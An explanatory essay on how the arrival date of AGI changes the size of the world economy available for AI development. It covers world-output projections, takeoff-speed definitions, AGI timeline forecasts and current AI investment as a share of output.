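# How the date AGI arrives affects the size of the world economy available for AI development

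## What is being estimated and why the arrival date matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Much of the forecasting about AGI concerns when it will arrive, but some forecasters also ask how fast AI would improve after that. The answer depends partly on the size of the world economy, because improving AI requires spending on chips, data centres, electricity and researchers. The questions are how much of the world's output could go into improving AGI if it arrived in 2028, how much could if it arrived in 2060, and whether the difference would change how fast AI improved.

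The estimate is a chain. It begins with the arrival date, T, and world output in that year, Y(T). The forecaster then picks an AI share, f, which is the fraction of world output that goes to improving AI. Multiplying the two gives the resources available per year:

resources = f × Y(T)

The last link is from those resources to takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI moves from one level of capability or economic effect to a much higher one.

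Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts world output in 2026 at about $128 trillion. If output grows by 2.5% a year after inflation, it will reach about $134 trillion in 2028 and $296 trillion in 2060, in 2026 dollars. If a tenth of output goes to AI in either year, the yearly budget would be about $13 trillion in 2028 and $30 trillion in 2060, which is 2.2 times as much.

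That difference is real but not huge. A society that put a fifth of its output into AI in 2028 would spend $27 trillion, almost as much as a society that put in a tenth in 2060. If the share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%, the budget could vary tenfold for that reason alone, and an economy growing at 2.5% a year would take about 93 years to grow that much. The budget therefore depends on both the arrival date and the share of output spent on AI.

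### World output and doubling times

World output, or gross world product (GWP), is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. It is the worldwide version of gross domestic product (GDP), which FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026) defines as the value added by all resident producers, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies. FRED lists the World Bank's figure for 2025 as $118.35 trillion. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (April 2026) gives $118.18 trillion for the same year, so there is little dispute about the present level.

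The choice of exchange rate makes much more difference. The IMF's April projection for world output in 2026 is $126.3 trillion at market rates and $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for what money buys in each country. The growth rates for 2026 also differ, at 2.6% and 3.1%, because purchasing power parity gives more weight to poorer countries, which tend to grow faster. Over the 32 years in the example, growth of 3.1% would multiply output by about 2.7 instead of 2.2. Market rates are probably the better guide for chips, which sell at similar dollar prices everywhere, but the worse one for local wages and building costs.

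Takeoff forecasters often describe growth by its doubling time, the number of years output takes to double. At a steady annual growth rate g, this is ln 2 / ln(1 + g). Output doubles every 28 years at 2.5% growth, every 3.8 years at 20%, and every year at 100%.

### AGI and its arrival date

The definition of AGI at the top comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. The definition is demanding because a "cognitive task" is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. A plumber's work therefore includes cognitive tasks such as making sense of the sights and sounds of a leak, choosing a plan, and deciding what the hands should do next. AGI in this sense can be one system or many narrow ones working together.

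Others define AGI differently. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. He had already said so in March, according to NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*, when asked about an AI that could launch and run a billion-dollar company. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind uses the term only for a machine with the full range of human cognitive ability. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the AGI era had begun but conceded, according to The Hornet, that the term is a "gray, fuzzy thing".

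The definition of AGI affects the estimate because it determines T. Two forecasters who agree on what existing AI systems can do could therefore still start from economies of different sizes. Under Huang's definition, T is 2026 and Y(T) is $128 trillion, with no further growth to include. Under Davidson's, T is the year in which AI can handle the plumber's diagnosis along with everything else. That year may well be later than 2026.

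Most forecasters spread probability over many years, and their beliefs about the date are called timelines. A person with short timelines thinks AGI will probably come soon. Uncertainty about the arrival date T makes world output at arrival, Y(T), uncertain too, and an average can hide this. For example, someone who gave even odds to 2028 and 2060 would expect world output of $215 trillion at arrival, but that figure doesn't match the projected output for either year.

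### Compute and effective compute

Much of the money would go on compute, the computation that developers use to train and run AI. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic operation. A count of FLOP leaves out the quality of the algorithms, so forecasters also use effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software.

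For the largest training run, Davidson writes this as a product:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

World output directly affects only the last factor. If chip prices and software stayed the same, a budget 2.2 times as large would buy 2.2 times the effective compute, or about a third of an order of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Money also has an indirect effect because it pays for research that improves software and chips. The extra progress from that research is much harder to estimate than the number of extra chips a budget buys.

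Running AI takes compute as well. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* gives a rough price. With chips that rented for about $1 an hour, and a common guess at how much computation a human brain does, a brain's worth of computing cost about $10 an hour. After AGI, money for compute can therefore also pay for the work of AI researchers.

### What "takeoff" means

The same report distinguishes two meanings of takeoff. Capabilities takeoff is about how quickly AI's abilities improve as they approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is about how quickly AI's effect on the world grows.

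A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can happen without the other. Regulation and safety worries might keep very capable AI out of most workplaces and ease only over decades, which would slow its impact. Or firms might adopt AI with shorter delays as it improves, and its impact would then grow faster than its capabilities. Impact also depends on physical inputs, such as the materials and machines needed to build a house. Thinking can't replace these, so Davidson expects that ten times as many AGIs might raise GDP by much less than a factor of two.

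*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines a slow takeoff in terms of world output, which must double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Even this "slow" takeoff involves growth several times the present rate, since output that doubles in four years grows 19% a year.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought somebody would build a slightly worse version of AGI before anybody built AGI itself, and that the worse version would already transform the economy. If he is right, Y(T), world output when AGI arrives, will be larger than a few decades of ordinary growth would make it, because earlier AI will have added to it.

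Davidson restates the idea as a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubled in 24 years (roughly the current pace), then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a takeoff fast if the ratio is 4 or more and slow if it is 2 or less. In the historical data Davidson uses, the doublings since 1913 all have ratios below 2, and those between 1100 and 1913 have ratios between 2 and 3. The only possible precedent for a fast takeoff is around the agricultural revolution, when the ratio may have been above 4.

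*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI can develop gradually and still produce a sudden jump in GDP. Suppose AI makes up 1% of the economy and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3%. World output then grows by 6%, 14%, 42% and 113% in successive years. In the four years before the last of these, output rises by only 79%, short of doubling, so by this measure the takeoff is fast, even though the AI sector grew at a constant rate throughout.

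The term "slow takeoff" can also be confusing. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* describes a long-held misreading of it as a takeoff that lasts longer on the calendar. Christiano's test identifies something closer to a smooth takeoff, which can be over sooner than an abrupt one. "Slow" also does not mean that AGI is far off, which is a matter of timelines.

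Davidson's main measure of takeoff is the number of years between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned by doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. AI can automate a task only if it can perform the task and there is enough compute to run the copies needed to replace every human who does it.

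The 20% mark is fairly arbitrary, as Davidson admits. A few isolated successes such as automated driving might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. Davidson puts the 20% mark at about $10 trillion a year, which is a fifth of what went to labour when world GDP was around $100 trillion and labour received about half of it. The same calculation with 2026 output gives nearly $13 trillion. These figures are what AI could add if firms used it wherever it was profitable, and actual GDP might lag well behind.

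Davidson also reports a measure based on actual growth, the time it takes world growth to rise from 5% to 20%. The measure excludes recoveries from disasters and wars. Otherwise, the period would have started in 2021, when the IMF recorded growth of 6.7% during the rebound from the pandemic.

These measures of takeoff speed cover different periods. Davidson's main measure covers the approach to AGI and ends at about the point where AGI can replace human cognitive work. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. According to the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. A "three-year takeoff" would happen before AGI by Davidson's measure and after it by Bostrom's. The budget at the arrival date, f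 × Y(T), bears most directly on the period after AGI. The period before AGI depends on spending in the years leading up to T.

### Who makes these estimates

Most people who work on this are researchers at AI safety organisations and their funders. Davidson wrote for a grantmaker, and Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, programmed the model for Davidson's report. They want to know how much time people would have to react. If takeoff is fast, little time passes between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return, and safety researchers have little time to work with systems that resemble dangerous AI but are not yet dangerous. AI progress also has less time to spread around the world, which raises the chance that one company or state gains an overwhelming lead.

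If takeoff is slow, weaker AI may change the world a great deal before AGI arrives, perhaps shifting the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity. Davidson suggests that this favours building up general influence over making specific plans.

If a later AGI would also mean a faster takeoff, people with long timelines have more years to prepare but less time to correct mistakes during the takeoff, so they should do more of the work in advance. This argument doesn't apply if the arrival date has little effect on takeoff speed.

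### The date and the economy affect each other

T depends on the economy, and the economy depends on AI, although the discussion so far has treated T as an input that a forecaster could set freely. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe a loop in which better AI automates more tasks, which has more economic impact, which attracts more investment, which produces better AI. Better AI also speeds up progress in hardware, which makes compute cheaper.

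Ordinary economic forecasts already include part of this loop. In October 2026 the IMF predicted world growth of 3.4% for 2027, 0.2 percentage points higher than its April forecast, and Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) attributes the improvement largely to investment in AI infrastructure. Investing in AI is different from AI doing more of the world's work, but it means even a cautious projection of Y(T) includes some of AI's effect on growth.

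Spending on AI also affects the arrival date, since more money should bring AGI sooner and limits on spending should delay it. Davidson notes that, for a given difficulty of training AGI, a faster takeoff means a longer wait beforehand, because weaker systems do less to speed up research. Late arrival and fast takeoff could therefore occur together even if the size of the economy played no part.

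Comparing 2028 with 2060 is less simple than the arithmetic, because if AGI hasn't arrived before 2060, something must have held AI back for decades. The technical problem may have been harder than people thought, or governments may have capped AI spending. A government that had capped spending for thirty years might not lift the cap as soon as AGI arrived.

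## Projecting world output to the arrival date

The simplest projection sets this feedback aside and lets world output grow at a steady rate until AGI arrives:

Y(T) = Y0 × (1 + g)^(T − t0)

Y0 is output in the starting year, t0, and g is the yearly growth rate after inflation. A forecaster chooses a definition of AGI, finds probabilities for T that use the same definition, and picks a measure of output and a growth rate. The formula then gives world output at each possible arrival date. Most of the difficulty is in the inputs.

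### Probabilities for the arrival date

Few people publish dates for AGI in exactly Davidson's sense. The nearest thing to a regular series comes from the AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might take off. Its August 2026 update defines AGI as AI that can match or beat the best human experts on almost any cognitive task, a somewhat higher bar than Davidson's standard of a human professional. The group also forecasts lesser milestones: an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire programming staff, and a superhuman AI researcher, which can also replace the company's human researchers.

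These dates moved a lot during 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. (The automated coder is as likely to arrive before the median date as after it.) A bigger change came in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

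In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even with the most aggressive version of their model, they had estimated a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they estimate a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

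Some forecasters moved less. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's estimate. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a broader group of forecasters, combined from the prediction platforms Metaculus and Manifold, who in December 2025 gave even odds of AGI by 2030. Most of the evidence behind the November forecasts came later.

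Past forecasting errors give some reason to lean towards early AGI dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected whatever the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done fairly well. But 18 months is a short test, and it provides very little evidence on whether to assign a 10% or 30% probability to AGI arriving after 2050.

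Since August, the AI Futures Project has also made its dates conditional on AI development going as fast as technically feasible. A forecaster who expects governments or companies to slow AI down needs to move some probability to later years before using those dates.

### Output and its growth rate

The IMF gives two figures for world output in 2026, one at market exchange rates and a higher one at purchasing power parity. At 3% annual growth, output would take about 19 years to rise from the lower figure to the higher one. The choice of figure affects any budget in dollars, but it doesn't affect the ratio of 2060 output to 2028 output if growth is the same, because the starting output, Y0, cancels out.

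Each measure has its own growth rate, so it is a mistake to apply one measure's growth rate to the other's output. Using a growth rate that includes inflation is a much worse mistake. The IMF's market-rate figures rise by 6.9% from 2025 to 2026, but real growth is only 2.6%, and the rest comes from inflation and changes in exchange rates. Extending the 6.9% rate to 2060 would give an economy 9.6 times as large as in 2026.

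Davidson assumes that output would grow about 3% a year without AI automation, which is a convenient round figure for the world. It may be a little high for a projection that runs for decades, because population growth is slowing. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) cites US Congressional Budget Office projections that American growth will fall from 2.1% in 2025 to 1.5% in 2045. Poorer countries have more room to grow, so world growth needn't fall that far.

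### Running the formula

With 2026 as the starting year, the formula gives these multiples of 2026 output:

| Yearly growth | 2028 | 2035 | 2044 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.04 | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.96 |
| 3% | 1.06 | 1.30 | 1.70 | 2.73 |
| 4% | 1.08 | 1.42 | 2.03 | 3.79 |

If the world economy grows 3% a year from $128 trillion in 2026, it reaches $136 trillion in 2028, $167 trillion in 2035 and $350 trillion in 2060. The growth rate hardly matters for an arrival in 2028, because output at 2% and 4% growth differs by less than 4%. By 2060, output is almost twice as large at 4% growth as at 2%. People who expect AGI very soon can more or less use today's output and focus on estimating the share that goes to AI.

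A spread of possible dates also makes expected output higher than output at the average date. Someone who gives even odds to 2028 and 2060 has an average date of 2044, when output at 3% growth would be 1.7 times the 2026 level. But the average of the two possible outputs is (1.06 + 2.73) / 2, or 1.9 times the 2026 level. Compound growth adds more output in the 16 years after 2044 than in the 16 years before it, so the late date raises the average more than the early date lowers it. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, and it holds for any spread of dates as long as growth compounds.

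Here is an example closer to the November forecasts. Suppose a forecaster puts 50% on 2027, which is the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues give, and then (this part is invented) 30% on 2035 and 20% on 2060. Mean output at arrival is:

0.5 × 1.03 + 0.3 × 1.30 + 0.2 × 2.73 ≈ 1.45

The probability-weighted mean of world output at the arrival date is about $186 trillion. Output would be $172 trillion in 2036, the average arrival date. Arrival in 2060 has a one-in-five probability but accounts for 38% of the mean.

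Even the correct mean has limited use, because the AI share may differ between 2027 and 2060 and takeoff speed probably doesn't rise in proportion to the budget. It is safer to calculate the takeoff speed for each date separately and average the speeds at the end, if an average is needed at all.

### When growth speeds up before AGI

World output has grown fairly steadily in recent decades, but over the last few thousand years its growth has sped up as the economy has got bigger. By one set of estimates, output didn't quite double between the year 1 and the year 1000, and then nearly tripled by 1700.

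David Roodman built a model of this pattern for Open Philanthropy in 2020, using estimates of world output that go back about twelve thousand years. In its simplest form, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × Y^b

Here s and b are constants. If b is zero, output grows at a steady rate. If b is above zero, each doubling of output raises the growth rate, so the next doubling takes less time. In this case, called hyperbolic growth, the doubling times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite number of years, at the end of which output in the equation becomes infinite. For an economy growing at rate g, the time left until then is 1 / (b × g).

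Roodman estimated b at about 0.55, which makes growth about 46% faster each time output doubles. His model includes random shocks, so it produces a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. Output can't be infinite, so the historical pattern has to break by then. Kokotajlo calculated that growth on the median path would be ten times as fast as before by about 2037, which is the speedup that one definition of transformative AI requires.

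The curve fits the long acceleration well but recent decades poorly. In 2019, the median path was 28 years from infinite output. With b at 0.55, the formula implies growth of about 6.5% a year at that point, around twice the actual rate. At the actual rate of 3%, the time left would be about 60 years, which moves the date to the 2080s. The median of 2047 therefore relies heavily on the economy returning to its earlier trend.

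The model is also awkward to use for Y(T), because output in 2060 is infinite in more than half of its simulated futures, which leaves no finite mean. It is mainly useful here as a reminder that 3% growth is a feature of the modern economy and could change, especially if AI starts to drive growth the way population growth once did.

Davidson tries to capture that change directly, by simulating an economy in which AI takes over more and more tasks. When AI takes over a task, the people who used to do it can move to the tasks that remain. If AI automates a fifth of all tasks, for example, output should rise by a factor of at least 1 / (1 − 0.2), or 1.25. In the simulations, output therefore speeds up well before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks:

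| Years before full automation | Median doubling time of world output (years) | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 | 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 | 9% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 169% |

The growth rates in the last column follow from the doubling times. If we join them into a single path, output is roughly four times its starting level a year before full automation and at least ten times that level when full automation arrives. Ten years of ordinary growth would have multiplied it by 1.3. The path is rough because Davidson took the median separately for each point, so it may not match any single simulation.

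If the simulation's growth rates were right, a decade of pre-AGI automation would enlarge the economy far more than ordinary growth would from 2028 to 2060. But Davidson warns that the simulation has no lag between developing an AI and deploying it, which strongly suggests that these rates are too high.

Recent growth figures support the warning. If AI could readily automate every cognitive task by 2029, the table implies growth of about 33% in 2027, but the IMF forecasts 3.4%. Either full automation will come well after 2029, or AI can get close to it while most of the economy changes little.

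In Sytsma's report for the research organisation RAND, AI that falls short of AGI has a much smaller effect. Sytsma simulated growth from 2025 to 2045 in two imagined worlds. In Tool World, AI only makes people more productive. For instance, a researcher with AI tools produces between 10% and 90% more ideas than one without. In Agent World, AI systems can work alone and perform as well as people, and they begin to multiply between 2026 and 2030. For each of 1,000 runs, Sytsma drew values for the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges.

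| | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

A few extreme runs greatly raise the Agent World average, and in some of them output ends up several orders of magnitude above Tool World's. At the median growth rate of 4.6%, output in 2045 would be only about 1.7 times what it would have been without AI. In about 2% of runs, Agent World grew slightly more slowly than Tool World because the agents were inefficient and short of compute. The model leaves out limits on electricity, which would constrain the largest populations of AI workers.

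Sytsma checked the no-AI growth rate against American budget projections, so to project Y(T) for the world, it makes more sense to add the differences between the rows to a world baseline than to use the growth rates directly. In Agent World, AGI, or something very like it, has already arrived, so nearly all of the extra growth comes after the arrival date. Using the 5.8% rate to project output up to AGI would count that later growth too early.

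Tool World is the better guide to the years before arrival, and it adds only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. From 2026 to 2060, that would make the economy about 7% larger than 3% annual growth would.

The gap between 7% and Davidson's tenfold comes mainly from different assumptions about AI that isn't yet AGI. In Tool World such AI helps people but never replaces them, while in Davidson's simulation it replaces them one task at a time, freeing them for other work. The second assumption seems closer to what is happening in AI research. Anthropic has published figures for the share of its research and development tasks at different levels of automation, and Lifland and colleagues extend the steep trend in these figures to project a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. But software research is a small part of the world economy, and a construction firm or a hospital may take years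 longer to hand over work that AI could already do.

### AGI without an economic boom first

Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that world output is a poor guide to how close powerful AI is. Faster growth comes some time after the AI that causes it. Kokotajlo cared most about a "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI would also cause this after a delay, and there is no particular reason to expect the economic delay to be shorter.

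Several things could lengthen the delay between AGI's arrival and faster world growth. To speed up the world economy, companies have to design new products and robots, test them, build factories and chip plants, and win customers from established firms. The first very capable AI might also be too expensive to replace many workers. At a million dollars a day, it would not be worth using for ordinary office work, but a political faction might pay that for a brilliant strategist. Rival states might also keep their best systems to themselves. Kokotajlo imagined a case in which research moves so fast that much better technology exists before earlier inventions have spread, and world growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between.

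*AI 2027* follows this order. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland explains that AI in the story goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year, during 2027. The rapid building of robots and factories starts only in 2028, so world output when AGI arrives is about what ordinary growth would have produced. The story shows that this sequence is internally consistent, but it isn't evidence that events will happen this way.

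Kokotajlo's historical example is less secure. By 1700, European powers had taken over most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans. The large rise in world growth that came with the Industrial Revolution happened well after that, so on this reading the decisive events preceded the growth.

One reply was that growth was already extraordinarily fast by then in the places that mattered. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Even the lower rate, sustained from 5000 BC to AD 1000, would have multiplied the population about 4,000 times, whereas the usual estimates are closer to 50 times. Kokotajlo accepted that output in the leading countries is a better measure than world output, and that the Industrial Revolution was weaker evidence for the argument than it had seemed.

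Christiano raises a more general objection. He expects a slightly worse AGI to come first, and that version should already be worth trillions of dollars, which should be visible in output. The argument is persuasive about how useful the earlier AI would be but less persuasive about timing, because a system that appears a year before AGI has only a year to affect GDP.

Davidson agrees with Christiano on gradual progress but gives two reasons to expect at most a short economic boom before AGI. First, AI that could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output would attract so much investment that AGI would probably follow within about ten years, unless AGI is extremely hard to train. Second, delays in deploying AI may take up much of that time. Davidson thinks it plausible that AI capable of killing everyone will exist before AI actually adds $10 trillion a year to world output.

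Davidson expects shorter lags in AI research and chip production because those activities aren't customer-facing and so meet less regulation and public distrust. An AI sector could therefore grow very quickly inside a world economy that is still growing at 3%. A forecaster who looked only at Y(T) would miss this, since most of the change would be in the AI share.

For arrival dates up to about 2030, ordinary growth is a reasonable assumption, because there is little time left for a boom and forecasts of world growth for 2027 show no sign of one. For later dates, it makes sense to calculate output both with and without a boom. If output grows at 3% throughout, in 2060 it is 2.7 times its 2026 level. If it grows at 3% until 2050 and then follows Davidson's path for a decade, it is about 20 times that level. Deployment lags would lower the second figure, perhaps by a lot.

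Such a boom would change the comparison between dates much more if it came before only the later one. If AGI followed the same tenfold boom whether it arrived in 2036 or 2060, the later economy would be only about twice as large as the earlier one, because only 24 years of ordinary growth would separate them. But if an arrival in 2027 came too soon for any boom, the economy at a 2060 arrival could be nearly 20 times as large as the economy at the 2027 one.

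### Errors to avoid

The easiest error is to count AI's effect on growth twice. IMF forecasts already include the current boom in AI investment, so a forecaster who adds a separate allowance for it counts it again. A forecaster also double counts by raising Y(T) to allow for AI and then using it as the starting point for a model that generates its own AI-driven growth, such as Davidson's or Epoch's GATE. An economy already ten times larger because of automation would then go through the same automation again in the model.

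A projection can also pair an arrival date with an output figure that doesn't fit it. The AI Futures Project describes one simple method that extends the revenue of the leading AI companies, about $20 billion in late 2025 and growing 4.1-fold a year, until it is comparable with world output. This revenue reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. With 3% growth, world output that year would be about $148 trillion, so AI companies' revenue would equal two-thirds of it. Anyone who uses this date needs to either assume a much larger economy in 2031 or explain why the rest of the economy would shrink.

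The definition of AGI can change the projection even more. A 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project also cites, gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. At 3% growth, output would be 1.9 times the 2026 level in 2047 and 14 times in 2116. The definitions are so similar that the gap probably reflects the wording of the questions more than it reflects AI itself, which is a reason not to rely on either date.

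Differences between milestones can also have little effect on projected output. Around the start of 2026, Lifland expected AI that matches top experts about two and a half years after an automated coder, and at 3% growth, output rises by only 8% in that time. Davidson's table needs more care because it counts back from full automation, which requires enough compute to replace every human worker. AGI in Davidson's sense could arrive before that compute exists.

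Finally, a single date leaves out too much, and readers may misunderstand what it represents. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but Lifland told AXRP that the median had moved later by publication. Changing the dates would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team changed little, and nearly all of them still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median, which comes before the average.

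In December 2025, Lifland forecast a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. At 3% growth, world output at those dates would be 1.05, 1.2 and 5.7 times its 2026 level. Weighting these by 30%, 40% and 30% gives a rough mean of 2.5 times, about double the figure for the median date. Lifland has since moved to much earlier dates, but anyone who still gives a 10% chance to the 2080s or later is allowing for an economy nearly six times today's size.

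## What share of world output could go to AI

The share of world output that goes to AI could change more than world output itself. In 2026 the world is investing about $1 trillion in AI, a little under 1% of its output, and some forecasters think the share could reach 10% or 20%.

### What the world spends now

Most estimates start from capital expenditure, or capex, the money firms spend on long-lasting assets such as buildings and machines. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives their total as $97 billion in 2020, $416 billion (0.35% of world output) in 2025 and $777 billion (0.61%) in 2026.

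Other counts include different companies. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720–740 billion. The research firm TrendForce also includes Oracle and four Chinese companies, for a total of $957 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

Some of this money is unrelated to AI. In the third quarter of 2026, about a third of Amazon's capex went outside its cloud business. The totals also leave out many smaller firms. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) adjusts for both problems. The bank's economists subtracted what the hyperscalers spent in 2022, because they think nearly all the growth since then went to AI. They then added AI-related investment by other public companies, private companies and firms outside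 the US. The result was about $1 trillion. Two cross-checks, one using AI suppliers' profits and the other using government investment and trade data, gave almost the same total.

| What the total includes | 2026 total | Share of $128 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Four US companies, all capex (Fitzgerald) | $720–740 billion | 0.57% |
| Hyperscalers, all capex (Vanguard) | $777 billion | 0.61% |
| Nine US and Chinese companies, all capex (Telecompaper) | $957 billion | 0.75% |
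| AI-related investment worldwide (Goldman Sachs) | $1 trillion | 0.78% |

Goldman's own figure for the last row is 0.9% of world GDP, presumably because it used a lower estimate of world output or rounded its total down. The four counts are close either way, so 0.8% is a reasonable starting value for f, and it matters little which companies are counted.

Whether the share is measured for the US or the world matters more. Goldman places $581 billion of the investment in the US, where it makes up 1.8% of GDP, twice the worldwide share. Estimates from official US statistics are lower. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, put AI infrastructure at about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. For this estimate, Epoch AI extended the 2015–2022 trend in computer purchases and attributed only purchases above that trend to AI, to exclude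 ordinary office computing. It then added data-centre construction and networking equipment.

Part of the gap is due to timing, because spending rose quickly during the year. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) reports that spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells had reached 2.5% of US GDP by the third quarter. That was about 1.2 percentage points above the 2009 to 2024 average of 1.3%. It still differs from the figure produced by Goldman's economists, who worked mainly from company accounts and had to estimate where each company's investment took place.

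### Double counting, and what counts as improving AI

Adding chip sales to these totals would count some spending twice. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for its third fiscal quarter, which ended in October 2026. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, and they had already recorded those chips as capex. Most of the other $47.5 billion came from smaller cloud companies and industrial customers, whose spending a count of hyperscalers misses.

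Adding the AI companies' computing bills would also count some spending twice. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Much of that was rent, which helps pay for machines already in the cloud companies' capex. Future commitments overlap too, and they cover many years. Google has $924 billion of purchase commitments and Anthropic has $895 billion, but Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* notes that Anthropic's include deals with Google and Amazon.

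Capex also leaves out running costs such as electricity and salaries, and it includes computers that serve customers rather than improve AI. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use.

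Counting only research computing gives a far smaller AI share. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, and takes Anthropic's figure to be $4.1 billion. Together that is about 0.01% of world output, roughly a thirtieth of the hyperscalers' capital spending. Other developers' spending would add to this total, but Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier developers.

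The smaller figure is closer to what has paid for recent progress at the leading companies, but the larger one, the 0.8% of output that the world invests each year, is a better guide to what a society could redirect once AGI arrived. A data centre used to answer customers' questions one month could run AI researchers the next. Even the larger figure understates what could be redirected, because chips from earlier years would also be available.

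### Where the share is heading

Goldman expects AI investment to reach 1.3% of world GDP in 2027 and 1.4% in 2028. The analyst consensus in Vanguard's chart is even flatter, with hyperscaler capex staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion from 2027 to 2030. On that path, the share would stop rising next year and then slowly fall as the economy grew.

Recent growth has been much faster than that. The four companies in Fitzgerald's count spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If worldwide AI investment grew 80% a year from its 2026 level while world output grew 3%, AI investment would pass 10% of output in 2031. Growth that fast must eventually slow, but analysts have been raising their forecasts. TrendForce raised its forecast for growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%, which would take spending by the nine companies it tracks past $1.5 trillion, and Goldman's strategists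 think the consensus forecast for 2027 is probably too low.

One academic estimate rose just as quickly. In March 2026 the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projected that the American data-centre buildout would cost 2.8% of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. By September, *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) put the figure at 3.6%, or $10.3 trillion in all. Part of the increase came from including early spending on projects that will finish after 2032. The estimate assumes that developers build most of what they have announced.

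### Earlier mobilisations

Large technology projects and wars give some idea of how much a country can devote to one purpose. The figures below are for the US.

| Episode | Share of US GDP | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | about 0.4% | peak year |
| Apollo programme | about 0.4% | peak year |
| Telecoms and fibre | 0.8% | average, 1996–2003 |
| Electrification | 1.1% | average, 1905–1925 |
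| Interstate highways | 1.6% | average, 1956–1973 |
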